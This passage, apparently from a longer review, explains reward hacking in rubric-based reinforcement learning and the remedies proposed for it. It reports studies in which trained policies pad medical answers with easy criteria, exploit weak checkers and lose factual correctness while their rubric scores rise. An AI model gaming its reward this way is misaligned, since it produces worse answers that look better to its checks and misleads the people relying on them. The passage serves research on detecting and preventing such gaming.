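Removing a direction resembles hiding a fact from a judge more closely than a length penalty does, and it worked better than hiding criminal records did. This may be because the test answers contained good evidence of quality, which the reward models could use instead of length. It may also be because choosing from 64 existing answers gives a policy less opportunity to find another proxy than long training does. The researchers did not train policies with the corrected reward models.

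### Better information from checklists

The retail chain's personality test helped managers find good workers without changing the racial mix of hires. For reward models, the closest remedy is to improve the evidence about content. Where no program can check the answer, as with medical advice or scientific explanations, developers have begun to use rubrics, which are checklists written for each prompt. A language model acts as a checker and decides which criteria an answer meets. The reward is usually

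total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

No criterion in a rubric has to mention length, and a better checker should make the reward more accurate. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by training policies with a weak and a strong checker. On medical questions, the weak checker agreed with a panel of three leading language models on 83 percent of criteria, and the strong checker agreed on 92 percent.

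The researchers looked at criteria that a policy had just learned to meet, according to its own checker, and measured how often the whole panel disagreed with that checker. With the weak checker, the rate of disagreement rose from 39 to 65 percent during training on medical questions. With the strong one, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Both checkers made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, but the weak one made about seven times as many. Better information therefore reduced the errors that training could exploit, as Phelps's model would predict.

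Training with the strong checker did not solve the problem. On medical questions, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy to the untrained model on 85.8 percent of prompts. When the same judges compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

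Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the content of the rubrics is responsible. About 90 percent of the weight was for including something, and less than 9 percent was for avoiding errors or unwanted material, so an extra sentence could earn points and rarely lost any. This evidence is only correlational, but two later papers tested the explanation by changing the reward.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) blames the way rubrics add up points. A correct decision about whether a patient needs urgent care may earn the same number of points as a reminder to drink water, although the reminder is far easier to produce. The paper calls the easiest criteria to meet "the rational target" for a policy. After a small model was trained on medical rubrics, its score on the same kind of rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0.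 The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

The researchers measured the incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the rubric reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

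Length alone does not explain the damage. Shortening the trained policy's answers by 42 percent did not improve their score on the physicians' criteria. A stronger penalty for drift restored that score only when it also stopped the policy from learning.

The researchers had more success when they grouped related criteria and gave credit only to answers that met all of them. Suppose there are two criteria, the right advice on urgent care and the reminder about water, and a policy gives the right advice 20 percent of the time. If each criterion earns half a point separately, including the reminder in 90 percent of answers instead of 50 raises the expected reward by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the two criteria are grouped for one point and are independent, the same change adds only 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. With the reminder at 90 percent, raising the rate of right advice from 20 to 60 percent would add 0.4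 × 0.9 = 0.36.

The full method also cancels a group's credit if the answer makes a specified serious mistake, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 and the rubric score to 35.0. This recovered 38 percent of the loss, so the policy still did much worse on the physicians' criteria than the untrained model. Ordinary rubrics did not cause harm on writing tasks, however, where judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained policy.

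### Counting what should not be there

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, had a checker examine every sentence as well as every criterion. A sentence counts as good only if it is factually correct and helps meet a criterion that other sentences have not already covered. Precision is the share of sentences that are good, and coverage is the usual rubric reward. If both get equal weight, the new reward is

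2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage).

Suppose an answer has ten sentences, five of them good, and its coverage is 0.60. The policy adds ten more sentences, one of them good. Coverage rises to 0.65, so the ordinary rubric reward goes up. But precision falls from 0.50 to 0.30, so the new reward falls from 0.55 to 0.41.

On medical questions, a policy trained with the ordinary reward beat the untrained model in 10.6 percent of comparisons, while one trained with the new reward beat it in 68.0 percent. Coverage was about the same, and answers were shorter by a factor of up to 2.6. The judge was a language model that did not see the rubric. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions, the win rate rose from 22.1 to 74.1 percent.

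This remedy penalises padding but not length itself, so a long answer loses nothing if every sentence is useful. It takes a lot of computation because the checker has to assess each sentence. The checker's judgements about which sentences are necessary also agreed only moderately with those of stronger models, so further training might teach the model to exploit the checker's mistakes.

Rubrics do not have to favour long answers. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) used general rubrics that include clarity and conciseness to choose between pairs of answers, then trained a policy on those choices. On the Arena-Hard test, the policy's win rate rose by 2.8 points, to 57.0 percent, when the evaluators controlled for style. Under the same control, the win rate of a policy trained with a Skywork reward model fell by 4.8 points from 55.1 percent.

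Better information is also a remedy for reward models, but it has to cover faults as well as merits. The job applicants in the retail study could not easily produce more of whatever the test rewarded, whereas a policy can easily add another relevant-sounding sentence. Experts may be better at noticing when such additions bury the main advice. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the physicians' criteria revealed the problem, but the researchers used them only for testing. To measure how much expert judgement improves the reward itself, researchers could train one policy on part of the physicians' criteria and another on ordinary rubrics, then test both on the remaining physicians' criteria.
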